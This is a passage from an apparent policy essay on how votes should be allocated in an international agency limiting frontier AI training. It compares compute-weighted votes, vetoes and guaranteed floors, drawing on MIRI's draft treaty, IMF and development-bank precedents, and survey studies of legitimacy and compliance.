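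Making a frontier chip resembles a decision that needs unanimity. Suppose that production needs the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and that no other country can replace any of them. Any one of the five could then stop production, and the Banzhaf index would give each a fifth of the voting power, regardless of how many chips it owned. This is too simple, because companies can find substitutes over time and an American firm, Micron, also makes the memory. But it probably shows who could enforce a limit on new chips better than a formula that gives the Netherlands almost no voting power.

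Countries that host data centres also matter, because enforcement would depend on their governments' help. MIRI's draft would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to list these clusters and would update the lists every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips within a country or across a border. American inspectors could not do much of this in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates without the local government. Transit states matter too, because smugglers move chips through third countries, where only local customs officers have the authority to open crates in port.

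MIRI's own estimates show how much an agreement would depend on other countries. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The Netherlands and South Korea are unlikely to use their leverage against the United States, which protects both militarily. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington some legal control over their sale. The leverage is therefore more useful for enforcing rules Washington supports than for imposing rules it opposes. Even so, an agency that allocated votes by ability to enforce rules would have to give many of them to states that build no frontier AI.

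### Powerful states might stay out

An agency without the United States would leave out more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Its members could restrain themselves and tighten their own export rules, but they could not limit most of the dangerous training. Someone who thinks equal votes are fairest might therefore still accept unequal ones to get the United States to join.

This is a claim about feasibility, and it doesn't make the result fair. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child won't be unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. The parents may have good reason to pay, but the kidnapper can't use the argument to justify taking the money, because the kidnapper makes its second premise true. An American government that says it will join only if it controls the agency is in a somewhat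 similar position.

The similarity is limited, because an American president may not control the decision. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president who wanted to join an agency might therefore honestly warn other governments that the Senate would reject a treaty giving states equal votes. Those governments would have no easy way to tell an honest warning from a bargaining tactic.

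The lack of weighted votes is at best a partial explanation for why the United States has not joined the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining beneath international waters. Forethought cites the Authority as a body that failed to bring in the United States without weighted voting. But in 1994 the United States signed a renegotiated agreement that gave collective vetoes to groups of investing, consuming and producing states (Braeuninger and Koenig 2000). The Senate never consented, and American opponents such as Groves (2012), in *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, object to royalties, fees and an unaccountable bureaucracy.

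#### What earlier organisations suggest

Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, argues that states accept unequal votes for a practical reason, having gradually realised that international organisations would not function otherwise. A principle of human equality might justify more votes for populous countries, but it can't explain why a richer or stronger country should have more votes than an equally populous one.

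Two cases from development finance support matching votes to power. In 1966 developing countries used their majority in the General Assembly to create a UN Capital Development Fund that they would control. Rich countries withheld their money, partly because of the voting rule, and the original plan failed. African states kept non-African countries out of the African Development Bank to avoid outside influence, and the bank then had trouble raising private capital. In 1973 it set up a separate fund in which rich donors held half the votes.

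The International Fund for Agricultural Development is a counterexample. Zamora's figures show that developed countries pledged $567 million (56% of the total), oil exporters $436 million, and other developing countries $9 million (less than 1%). Each group had a third of the votes. The United States joined with about 12% of all votes.

Rich countries could be generous because a farming fund did not threaten their main interests. They would have more at stake in an AI agency. Zamora cites a study of 80 governmental organisations, which found that those dealing with members' vital interests were the most likely to use weighted votes and high decision thresholds. The leading AI states would therefore probably demand strong protection, but a high threshold can protect them without giving them a majority of the votes.

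*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) helps in judging how much protection is enough for states that lose a vote. As Forethought summarises it, a voting rule creates decision costs, which are the time and effort needed to get enough support, and exploitation costs, which are the harms to the losing states. A higher threshold raises decision costs because more states must agree, but lowers exploitation costs because a majority can override fewer states.

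Under a compute formula, the United States could decide almost immediately, but every other member would face the risk of exploitation. Equal votes would shift much of that risk to the United States. A US veto would protect the United States, and the other members would then need protection only from rules that it also supported. However, decisions would be slower and deadlock more common, which could be dangerous if a new model required an urgent response.

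Posner and Sykes find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, and blame the difficulty of designing a good one more than the selfishness of great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which the price of votes is the square of the number a member buys, so one vote costs 1 unit and ten votes cost 100. Members can show how strongly they feel, but dominating a decision becomes expensive. Posner and Sykes accept that the system may be too unusual to adopt soon. In an AI agency, it would favour rich states unless every member received the same budget of voting credits, or a budget based on something like population.

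#### Who else has to join

The argument from participation is that powerful states will join an agency only if they have some control over it. If so, a compute formula would keep China out, because China would have no voting power at ordinary thresholds, and the agency needs China too. The argument therefore supports special protection for states that the agency can't do without, not votes in proportion to chips.

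Many organisations seem to give more control to members whose money or cooperation is essential. The founders of the UN gave five states permanent seats and vetoes in the Security Council largely because they thought the Council could not enforce its decisions without those states' support. But each state got the same veto, even though their economies and armies differed greatly in size in 1945.

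Weak states also need a reason to join. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that a right to leave insures them against later decisions that might turn against their interests. In their analysis of organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where members decided by weighted or majority vote than where they decided unanimously. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* adds that rights to block decisions let weak states ask powerful ones for concessions. At the negotiations that created the IMF in 1944, weak states feared that weighted votes would expose them to later changes in policy.

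A right to leave the agency gives the most bargaining power to states that already have some. It would do little to protect Barbados, which would still be exposed to dangerous AI after leaving and, under MIRI's draft, would lose access to AI chips. The Netherlands could make a more credible threat to leave, because the agency would need its export controls.

### What Washington has said

American officials have objected to international authority over AI more than to any particular way of allocating votes. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to establish centralised control of AI. A year later the United States warned the Council against a drift toward global governance. It supports some international work on AI, such as the General Assembly resolution it led in 2024,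 but that resolution was not binding.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, write that Washington is wary of multilateral forums, while China wins support in developing countries by talking about development and inclusiveness. They argue that the United States should help shape multilateral rules instead of treating any international intervention as a restriction on its sovereignty. They fear that otherwise Chinese standards will spread and American companies will face higher costs abroad. They also suggest that Washington's preference for light regulation may be changing after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could exploit previously unknown software flaws on an unprecedented scale.

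These statements weaken the case for offering the United States votes in exchange for joining. Its decision may depend more on how much it fears AI than on how many votes it is offered. A government that rejects global governance might turn down an agency in which it had 72% of the votes, and other states would have given up their influence in negotiations for nothing. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 even though it had the right to reject new health regulations. But a government that had become seriously worried about AI might accept a veto alone, because it would need other countries to stop dangerous training on their territory.

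MIRI's researchers similarly acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the danger. Today's American position is therefore not necessarily a permanent limit on what is feasible.

### Why major states would want a veto over chip rules

A government that loses a vote in an ordinary international organisation can often ignore the decision. That would be much harder if the agency's rules were built into the government's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a system in which chips accept new rules only with the cryptographic signatures of designated governments. Leaving the treaty would not remove the rules from a state's existing chips. The state would have to start making unrestricted chips, which would give other countries time to react.

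The rules would also expire, perhaps every three months, to make owners install the latest version. A chip without valid rules would shut down or allow only a limited range of computations. A coalition that controlled the signatures could therefore disable a rival's data centres by refusing to renew its rules, or threaten to do so to get something else. A major state that depended on AI for its economy and defence would be reckless to accept this without some way to protect itself.

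The simplest protection is to require every approver to sign any change. But the most risk-tolerant approver would decide how strict the rules could be, and each additional approver would make agreement slower. More worryingly, a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign the update that would close that loophole, leaving every other state bound by rules that it could break.

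A refusal to sign would be less dangerous if changing the rules and renewing them had different voting thresholds. A new restriction could require every approver's agreement, while a simple majority could extend the existing rules. No single state could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. This would not close the secret loophole, but it would give major states most of the protection they could fairly ask for.

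Small states also have good reason to want a way to stop the agency, because nobody can predict the effects of AI very well and their governments may not be able to foresee how the agency will use its powers. Bangladesh, for example, might depend on AI chips for its hospitals and have no domestic industry to supply them. The proposal would let smaller states act together as one approver, so they could collectively block a harmful change that none of them could block alone.

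### What MIRI's draft gives the United States and China

MIRI's draft openly bases its voting rule on power. It says the United States and China will realistically have an "outsized say" over restrictions, supply and research, given their current positions in AI. The two would form the first executive council and decide by consensus. They could add other members later, probably powerful states or those with special leverage over AI, and could invite further states to join their discussions without voting. The draft favors letting only a few states modify the agreement so that it can respond quickly.

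The draft also gives the two countries a veto over other states' training runs, in addition to the veto over their own obligations. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10²² operations in about a week. A university in Lahore might therefore need American and Chinese approval for a fairly modest project, while Pakistan would have no equivalent power over American or Chinese projects.

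The likely justification is distrust. Neither the United States nor China would stop developing stronger AI unless it could be sure that nobody else was developing it secretly, and both would want to check the evidence themselves. That is a good reason to let their inspectors into the university, but a weaker reason to let them refuse permission, because either government could use that power to hold back a competitor. An independent technical body could decide after both sets of inspectors had reported.

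The same limits on training can be combined with very different voting rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book about superintelligence, shares much of its wording with MIRI's draft and bans training above the same level. But it would give every member one vote in a general conference and base budget contributions on the UN's scale. A council of 15 would include the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states, each with one vote and no veto. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so eight members could overrule the United States and China together.

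Going by the four replies, I think MIRI's draft gives the leading states power over others that they don't need, while the website's draft gives them too little protection for either of them to be likely to join.

### More votes, a veto or neither

None of the four replies shows that fairness requires votes in proportion to compute. They support different kinds of protection, and only the argument from participation might justify extra votes.

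| Reply | More votes? | A veto? | What it supports best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-hosting states bear the costs | No | Over their own new obligations | An opt-out, and a block on budgets they would fund |
| They create the risk | No | No | Heavier duties, and a right to refuse dangerous orders |
| They can enforce the rules | No | Only over the use of their own resources | A similar right for chip suppliers and host states |
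| They might not join | Only if they would refuse a veto | Yes, for states the agency can't do without | Whatever concession is the smallest that works |

A veto is very different from a majority. In the earlier agency of twelve members, A has 75 votes, B has 15 and ten small members have one each. Suppose instead that every member has one vote and a proposal needs seven to pass. The agency could also require A's consent, or that of both A and B. The table gives each member's Banzhaf power and the share of all possible voting patterns in which a proposal passes.

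| Rule | A | B | Each small member | Proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by compute, two-thirds needed | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Equal votes, seven needed | 8% | 8% | 8% | 39% |
| Equal votes, seven needed, A has a veto | 27% | 7% | 7% | 25% |
| Equal votes, seven needed, A and B have vetoes | 25% | 25% | 5% | 16% |

With two vetoes, the ten small members together still have about half of the voting power, compared with none under the compute formula. A and B need five of them to pass anything. But deadlock is more likely, since proposals pass less than half as often as under equal votes without vetoes. Real governments would not vote at random, but each additional veto would make new rules harder to adopt. Small states would therefore have good reason to insist on strict limits in the treaty itself before agreeing to let anyone block later changes.

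## Do organisations with unequal votes lose legitimacy, members or compliance?

Organisations with unequal votes probably lose some legitimacy with the public, and perhaps some compliance, but they lose very few members. Almost every country belongs to the IMF, including most of those that complain about their share of its votes.

Surveys can measure legitimacy only in the sociological sense. The experiments on this subject did not concern AI, and most tested something only loosely related to weighted votes, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

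### What the public thinks of an equal say

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. A control group rated its confidence in an organisation from 0 to 10. The other respondents first read one of six kinds of favourable statement about the organisation. The experiment had three rounds, on the UN's work on military conflicts, the UN's work on climate change, and the IMF. The table shows how much each statement raised confidence above the control group's.

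| What people read | All three rounds | IMF only |
|---|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| It responds on time | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| It holds its meetings in public | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Its actions are effective | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| All countries have an equal say | 0.26 | 0.20 (not significant) |

The statement about an equal say had the smallest effect, about a quarter of a point. It was also the only statement that did not clearly raise confidence in the IMF, where votes are very unequal. The ranking is uncertain, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the overall effect of an equal say runs from about 0.05 to 0.46. An equal say might therefore matter as much as effectiveness.

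The experiment tested only positive information. No participant read that one country could block the IMF's most important decisions. Dellmuth and colleagues point out that people usually react more strongly to negative information than to positive, so an AI agency might lose more than a quarter of a point if people learned that the United States controlled it.

The statements affected confidence in the IMF most, had a smaller effect on confidence in the UN on security, and had no statistically significant effect on climate. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that people hold an organisation to higher standards when it has more authority over states. If so, the public would judge an AI agency with binding powers more strictly than it judges the UN's Global Dialogue.

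A 2011 study by Tana Johnson comes closer to the question of unequal votes. According to Dellmuth and colleagues, Johnson found that organisations are seen as less legitimate when they give states such as the United States and Russia a special say, for example through a veto. But these organisations differ from others in many ways, so comparing them cannot easily isolate the veto's effect.

*Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022) reports a survey of 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Respondents chose between alternative versions of the UN that differed in nine features, and their choices showed how much each feature mattered.

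*Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the researchers' summary in Good Authority, reports that people did not, on average, want to abolish vetoes. Respondents in China, Russia and the United States tended to support their own countries' vetoes, while those in Argentina, India and Spain disliked the present arrangement. Both groups favoured giving vetoes to other major countries. More generally, people's preferences depended partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence.

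An Indian who dislikes a compute formula might therefore be objecting to India's small share, and might feel differently about a formula that gave India 18% of the votes. The experiment also varied how votes were distributed between countries. That result would be more direct evidence, but the summary does not include it.

The least popular option in all six countries was to make UN decisions binding only on the states that accept them. This is a problem for proposals to protect the leading AI states with an opt-out. An opt-out might reassure the US government but still seem too weak to most people, including Americans.

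### What officials expect governments to do

In *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance*, Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) surveyed 978 officials from 35 bodies, including the IMF, the World Bank and the IAEA. These officials see more of countries' decisions about whether to comply with international rules than the public, which does not make those decisions. Each official read about an imaginary organisation and predicted how well its members would comply. The researchers scored the answers from −2 to 2.

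The description varied at random in four ways. One was whether all members could participate in decisions or a few powerful members dominated. Open participation raised expected compliance by 0.145. Economic sanctions raised it by 0.17 compared with naming and shaming offenders. Independent monitoring and outside experts made no clear difference.

These effects are small, since 0.145 is about an eighth of the standard deviation of the answers. If the same figures held for an AI agency, dominance by a few states would reduce compliance nearly as much as the power to impose economic sanctions would increase it.

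The result is not very robust. Tokhi and colleagues counted "don't know" answers as the midpoint of the scale. When they left those answers out, the effect of participation narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level in two of their five models. Only about 8% of the officials they invited took part, and governments may not act as officials expect.

The experiment also does not directly test weighted votes. A few states can dominate an organisation in which all votes are equal, and a member with 0.026% of the votes still literally has an opportunity to participate. But officials would probably regard a formula that gave one state 72% of the votes as domination.

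*Who performs better* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) examined how legitimate and effective international organisations seem to the people who work at them. According to Forethought's summary, perceived legitimacy was higher in regional organisations, in those that gave access to non-state groups, and in those where diplomats deliberated. The summary lists no effect of weighted votes. Rules requiring consensus were associated with lower perceived problem-solving, which is a reason not to assume that unanimity would be a better alternative to unequal votes.

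### Does weighting reduce compliance?

The claim that weighted voting reduces compliance comes mainly from theory. Blake and Payton (2015) explain the reasoning in *Balancing design objectives*. Under unanimity, a state can veto any decision it would not want to follow, so the decisions that pass need little enforcement. Under majority voting, a state will sometimes lose, but it has a reason to respect the result because it can hope to win next time. A state with a very small weighted vote has no veto and little hope of winning, so it has less reason to comply.

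Unequal votes may plausibly reduce compliance, but Blake and Payton did not test this. They recorded the voting rules of 266 organisations, and features such as subject and number of founders, but not whether members obeyed decisions. Even a direct comparison of compliance would be hard to interpret, because many organisations with weighted votes are lenders. The IMF can withhold the next part of a loan from a government that breaks its conditions, while the WHO, which gives each member one vote, has no similar way to enforce its decisions.

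The data are more useful for showing which organisations choose which rule. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity, according to Forethought. The founding members' level of democracy made no significant difference, so democracies do not seem to insist on equal votes in international organisations. An agency that limited dangerous AI training would resemble a security organisation more than the lenders and commodity bodies that usually weight votes, and governments have often insisted that every member of a security organisation has a veto.

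Organisations with weighted votes appear to be efficient and to operate with an unusually high degree of consensus, according to Zamora, whom Forethought cites. Zamora attributed this to well-defined tasks that do not threaten individual members, objective criteria for decisions and competent staff. An AI agency might have competent staff, but its tasks would threaten some members a great deal.

Consensus is also weaker evidence of satisfaction than it seems. Blake and Payton note that states often see little value in forcing a vote they know they would lose. If the United States had 72% of the votes in an AI agency, the other members might rarely bother to vote against it, and the records would then show almost perfect agreement.

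### The alternatives that dissatisfied states have founded

Governments that dislike an organisation's rules can found another one without leaving the first. Three cases are relevant to AI, although only the New Development Bank was clearly a reaction to weighted votes.

Developing countries pushed for the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which began in 1964 as an alternative to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). GATT's members already had equal votes, but this gave developing countries little influence because the large trading nations negotiated the important tariff cuts mainly among themselves. UNCTAD organised its members into formal political blocs, and developing countries made up a majority of the membership, but the binding trade rules continued to come from GATT.

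The New Development Bank is a better example of a revolt against weighted votes. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to found it in 2014, when the US Congress had not yet approved the IMF reform they wanted. Each founder took an equal share of the capital and received an equal vote, even though China's economy was larger than the other four combined.

However, the founders kept the principle that votes follow capital. Bangladesh and Egypt, which joined later, have only a few per cent of the votes between them, and the founders' combined share can't fall below 55%. The five governments objected to their own weights in the older institutions more than to weighted voting itself. A government that objects to votes by compute might welcome a different formula that favours it. This fits what Ghassim and colleagues found about the public.

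#### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's WAICO is the only one of the three that deals with AI. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more states signed soon after.

The agreement gives WAICO a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, as SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* explains. (SESEC is a European project that follows technical standards in China.) The Council's voting rule still does not appear to be public, so governments' signatures are not evidence that they prefer any particular rule.

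WAICO was not an escape from weighted votes either. SESEC calls it a developing-country-oriented counterpart to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which has links to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD decides by unanimity, but most of WAICO's members do not belong to it, so the problem for them was exclusion.

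The membership is large but not very representative of the governments that have complained. A Chinese research centre estimated that the first 37 members had nearly half the world's population, but national population figures suggest about 40%, and China accounts for over two-fifths of that. The 37 included South Africa and Pakistan but not India, Nigeria, Bangladesh, DR Congo, Türkiye, Argentina or Barbados, although all of them asked the UN in September for a say, access or the freedom to make their own choices about AI.

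Joining WAICO also requires little of a government. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). SESEC also lists training, joint research and matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. A government might join for these benefits and still refuse to let the same organisation license its laboratories.

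SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will give its members a real choice of approaches or lead them to adopt Chinese standards. Most members have limited AI capabilities, so the second outcome is quite possible whatever the voting rule. A state that turned to WAICO to avoid American control could end up with China as its dominant partner instead.

### Why states stay in organisations with weighted votes

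The IMF is the strongest evidence that unequal votes do not drive members away. Every UN member except Cuba, North Korea and Monaco belongs to it, and years of complaints and stalled reforms have not led many to leave.

China's own development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), also uses weighted votes, based on contributions. It opened in 2016 and has about 100 members. Forethought puts the British share of votes at around 3% and the Dutch share at around 1%. By contrast, the United States recently left the WHO, where members have equal votes.

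Poor countries stay in the IMF partly because leaving would deprive them of a lender they might badly need in a crisis, and might also scare off private investors. According to Forethought, some developing countries supported weighted votes in development banks and commodity agreements even in the 1960s and 1970s, when developing countries were campaigning against such votes.

Loans can't be the whole explanation, because the United Kingdom and the Netherlands don't borrow from the AIIB. The Netherlands also belongs to the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, where it has a minority of the weighted votes and has never needed a rescue. These governments may accept small shares because they have fairly little to lose. If other members outvote the Netherlands in a bank, the bank might make a bad loan, partly with Dutch money, but it can't tell the Netherlands what to do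 at home.

Forethought thinks weighted votes would probably be feasible among Western allies, but recognises that states may accept them only in lending bodies, or only where members contribute a lot of money. ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor, weights votes by contributions but lends nothing, which is some evidence that lending is not essential. The European Union has about 45% of ITER's votes, and the other members, including the United States, China, India and Russia, have around 10% each.

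ITER is encouraging for supporters of a weighted AI agency, since it shows that the United States and China can both accept a smaller vote than another member's in a technology project. But its terms are very different from those of a compute formula. No member has a majority, and the budget, new members, amendments and several other matters require unanimity. China can accept 10% of the votes partly because it can veto the decisions it cares about most.

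States also stay in organisations that may treat them unequally. *The Global Democratic Deficit* reports that about 70% of World Bank and IMF funds go to countries with close ties to the G7, measured by their cooperation agreements, while about 20% of UN funds go to countries with close ties to the five permanent members of the Security Council. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure closeness to different groups, and the working paper presents the pattern as an association, not as proof that votes cause it.

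If votes do influence where the money goes, an AI agency with similar voting weights might favour America's friends when it granted licences or chose whom to inspect. A country could be harmed by this for years and still stay if leaving would harm it more.

### An agency that mainly restricts

An AI agency that limited training would have no loans to offer. Its main benefit would be safety, and a state could get most of that without joining. If the agency stopped an American company from training a dangerous model, that would protect Barbados whether or not it was a member. But members would have to admit inspectors, keep track of their chips and perhaps give up some projects. A government with almost no voting power would have little reason to accept those duties.

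The agency would therefore need to offer something else, such as access to models or a share of profits, or threaten outsiders with the loss of chips or trade. Forethought's plan does both. These incentives would probably work. A compute-weighted agency that controlled access to advanced AI might attract nearly every country, but its membership would then be poor evidence of its legitimacy.

Resentment of the voting rule would more likely affect how well members cooperated. A government could join and collect the benefits, but put little effort into looking for undeclared data centres or tell its customs officers that smuggled chips were a low priority. An AI agency might never learn about a cluster that the local authorities had chosen not to find, whereas a bank notices when a borrower misses a payment. Even the modest loss of compliance that officials expect from domination could therefore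 be serious, since a single hidden project might defeat the agency's purpose.

A rival organisation would do more harm to an AI agency than to a bank. The New Development Bank adds to the supply of loans, and a country can borrow from both it and the World Bank. But if a second AI agency allowed larger training runs than the first, developers could move to the second agency's member countries, which would make the first agency's limits ineffective.

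WAICO is not such a rival at present, because none of its published functions involves licensing or limiting model training. But China could still bring other governments into WAICO if an American-led agency gave China no voting power. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the IMF's founding agreement in 1944 but never joined. The IMF could operate without it, whereas an agency to limit frontier AI would need China.

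## How large must a guaranteed minimum share be to matter?

If an AI agency weighted votes by compute and decided by simple majority, it would have to divide about a third of all votes equally among its members before the United States lost its majority. International lenders that divide some votes equally among their members set aside much less, from under 1% to 20% of the total. A smaller guaranteed share can matter only if the agency needs more than a simple majority to act.

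### The blended formula

A guaranteed minimum share, or floor, is a part of the total vote that states receive whatever their capacity. The simplest version divides a fraction *f* of the vote equally among all *n* members, and the rest by capacity. A state with a share *c* of the members' capacity then has

weight = *f*/*n* + (1 − *f*)*c*

Votes follow capacity alone when *f* is 0 and are equal across states when *f* is 1. A state with no compute gets only the first term, *f*/*n*.

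To find the floor that brings a state down to some level *t*, set its weight equal to *t* and solve:

*f* = (*c* − *t*) / (*c* − 1/*n*)

If all 193 UN members join, and the United States has 75% of the capacity and China 15%, as in the supercomputer figures, *f* must be 0.25/0.745, or 33.6%, for the American share of the votes to fall to half. The same calculation for the two countries together uses their combined capacity of 90% and 2/*n* instead of 1/*n*.

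| What the floor achieves | Floor needed | United States | China | A state with no compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States falls below two-thirds | 11.2% | 66.7% | 13.4% | 0.06% |
| Both together fall below two-thirds | 26.2% | 55.5% | 11.2% | 0.14% |
| United States falls below half | 33.6% | 50.0% | 10.1% | 0.17% |
| Both together fall below half | 45.0% | 41.5% | 8.5% | 0.23% |
| United States falls below one-third | 55.9% | 33.3% | 6.9% | 0.29% |
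| United States falls below 15% | 80.6% | 15.0% | 3.3% | 0.42% |

The newer estimate of 72% and 10% lowers these floors somewhat. The United States would hold less than half the votes with a floor of 31%, and the two countries together would with a floor of 40%. The floor would still have to be 80% to bring the United States below the 15% needed to block a decision.

The number of members matters far more to small states than to the leading ones, which it hardly affects. If only 50 states joined, the United States would still lose its majority once the floor reached about 34%, but a state with no compute would then have 0.68% of the votes instead of 0.17%.

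### Why a fixed number of votes erodes

The IMF's founders gave every member 250 basic votes, plus votes in proportion to its quota. In 1945 the basic votes of the 45 members came to 11,250 out of 99,390, or 11.3%, according to a 2003 IMF staff paper. By 1958 they had risen to 15.6% of the total, because 23 more countries had joined and quotas had barely grown. Repeated quota increases then cut the figure to 8.1% in 1978 and 2.1% in 1998. Each member still had 250 basic votes, but the total number of votes had grown about twentyfold since 1958.

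Suppose ten members have 10 basic votes each and 900 quota votes between them, so basic votes are 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. If every quota doubles, basic votes fall to 100 out of 1,900, or 5.3%. If basic votes were instead fixed at 10% of the total, each member's would rise from 10 to 20, for a total of 200 out of 2,000.

The IMF eventually made this change. In *Reform of Quota and Voice in the International Monetary Fund* (2008), its executive board recommended that basic votes always equal 5.502% of total votes, which would roughly triple each member's basic votes. The number of basic votes adjusts automatically when quotas or membership change, and no IMF body can interfere with the adjustment. The reform took effect in March 2011, after 117 members with 85% of the votes had ratified it (IMF, 2011).

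The new rule stopped basic votes from shrinking as a share of the total, but restored only about half of their original share. A session paper from the G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates on IMF and World Bank issues, called for a return to 11.3% at the IMF and 10.87% at the World Bank. Raising the share requires an amendment with 85% support, so the United States can block it.

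The distinction would matter far more in an AI agency, because compute grows much faster than IMF quotas ever did. Suppose a treaty gave each member a fixed number of votes, which together made up 34% of the total at first, and gave out further votes for each unit of compute. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.5 times a year, roughly its recent rate, the guaranteed share would shrink to 17% after one year and 3% after three. The equivalent share at the IMF took about four decades to fall from 15.6% to 2.1%. A treaty could also avoid the problem by fixing the total number of votes and dividing them by percentage from the start.

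### How large are existing floors?

*Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context* (Lichtenstein, 2018) compares several development banks. The Asian Development Bank has always reserved 20% of its votes as basic votes, which are divided equally among members. The African and Inter-American banks instead gave each member a fixed number of basic votes, which have shrunk to less than 1% of the total. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development has no basic votes. The table applies the various minimum shares to an AI agency with 193 members.

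| Source of the floor | Equal votes, as a share of the total | United States in an AI agency | A state with no compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| African and Inter-American development banks | Under 1% | Over 74% | Under 0.01% |
| IMF in 2003 | 2.1% | 73.4% | 0.01% |
| IMF and World Bank since their reforms | About 5.5% | 70.9% | 0.03% |
| IMF in 1945 | 11.3% | 66.6% | 0.06% |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | 12% | 66.1% | 0.06% |
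| Asian Development Bank | 20% | 60.1% | 0.10% |

None of these floors would end an American majority. They have more effect in the banks themselves, where the largest member starts with a much smaller share, but even there they tend to leave its veto in place.

At the IMF, quotas alone would give the United States about 17.4% of the votes. Basic votes reduce this to 16.5%, which is still above the 15% it needs to block major decisions. On current quotas, restoring basic votes to their original 11.3% of the total would leave the United States with about 15.5%. It would lose its veto only if basic votes made up about 14% of the total. *Optimising the decision threshold* reports earlier research by Leech and Leech, who found that restoring the original basic votes would improve representation for poorer countries but leave the United States with outsized power.

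The IMF's floor of basic votes more than doubles Barbados's vote total but still leaves it with a tiny share. Around 1,450 of Barbados's 2,397 votes are basic votes, and its total is 0.05% of the roughly five million votes in the IMF.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) recalculates its basic votes so that they always make up 12% of the total. Each founding member also has 600 extra votes, which together added about 3% at the start. China was due to provide 30.34% of the capital but have only 26.06% of the votes, according to Global Trade Review's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel*. That was still enough to block decisions that needed 75%. If the founders had instead copied the Asian Development Bank's 20% floor, China would have had about 24.6% of the votes and no veto.

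Founder votes would be a poor model for helping states without frontier AI. They reward governments for joining early, which could help an agency that needs members, but they would further disadvantage governments that lacked the staff to negotiate at the start.

#### Whose votes pay for the floor

The blended formula takes votes from every state in proportion to its capacity, so most of the votes used for the floor come from the United States. Forethought's plan instead fixes the American share at 52% of the equity and reserves 10% for countries in good standing. The reserve therefore comes entirely out of what other investors could have bought, and the United States would keep its majority even if the reserved equity carried votes.

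If Forethought had set aside the 10% first and given the United States 52% of the rest, the American share would have been about 47%. A government negotiating for a floor should therefore ask which members' voting shares will shrink to provide it, as well as how large it will be.

### Adding population

An equal floor gives India no more than Barbados. The American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed a formula for the UN General Assembly that also counts people. As Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, defines it, a state's weighted vote is

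WV = (*P* + *C* + *M*) / 3

*P* is the state's share of the population of all UN members, *C* is its share of contributions to the UN budget, and *M* is its share of the membership, which is the same for every state. The three terms stand for democracy, economic capacity and sovereign equality.

In 2004 this would have given the United States 9.1% of the votes, China 7.7%, India 6.0% and the smallest states 0.17% each. Schwartzberg calculated that 158 of the 191 members would lose weight, with their combined share falling from 83% to 38%. He argued that they should accept this because the Assembly would gain the power to make some binding decisions, which would make the smaller share worth more.

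A later version by Dahl, Groff and others uses the size of each economy instead of budget contributions. For an AI agency, *C* could be a state's share of compute. The table uses compute share in this way, with the 2017 population figures from *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly*, and treats India's compute as zero for simplicity. Each 1% of world compute would add a third of a percentage point to India's vote. The table also includes, for comparison, an equal floor of 65%, which would give the United States the same share as the three-part average.

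| State | Compute only | Equal floor of 65% | Average of membership, population and compute | Average of membership, population and economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 8.3% |
| China | 15% | 5.6% | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| India | 0% | 0.34% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| Barbados | 0% | 0.34% | 0.17% | 0.18% |

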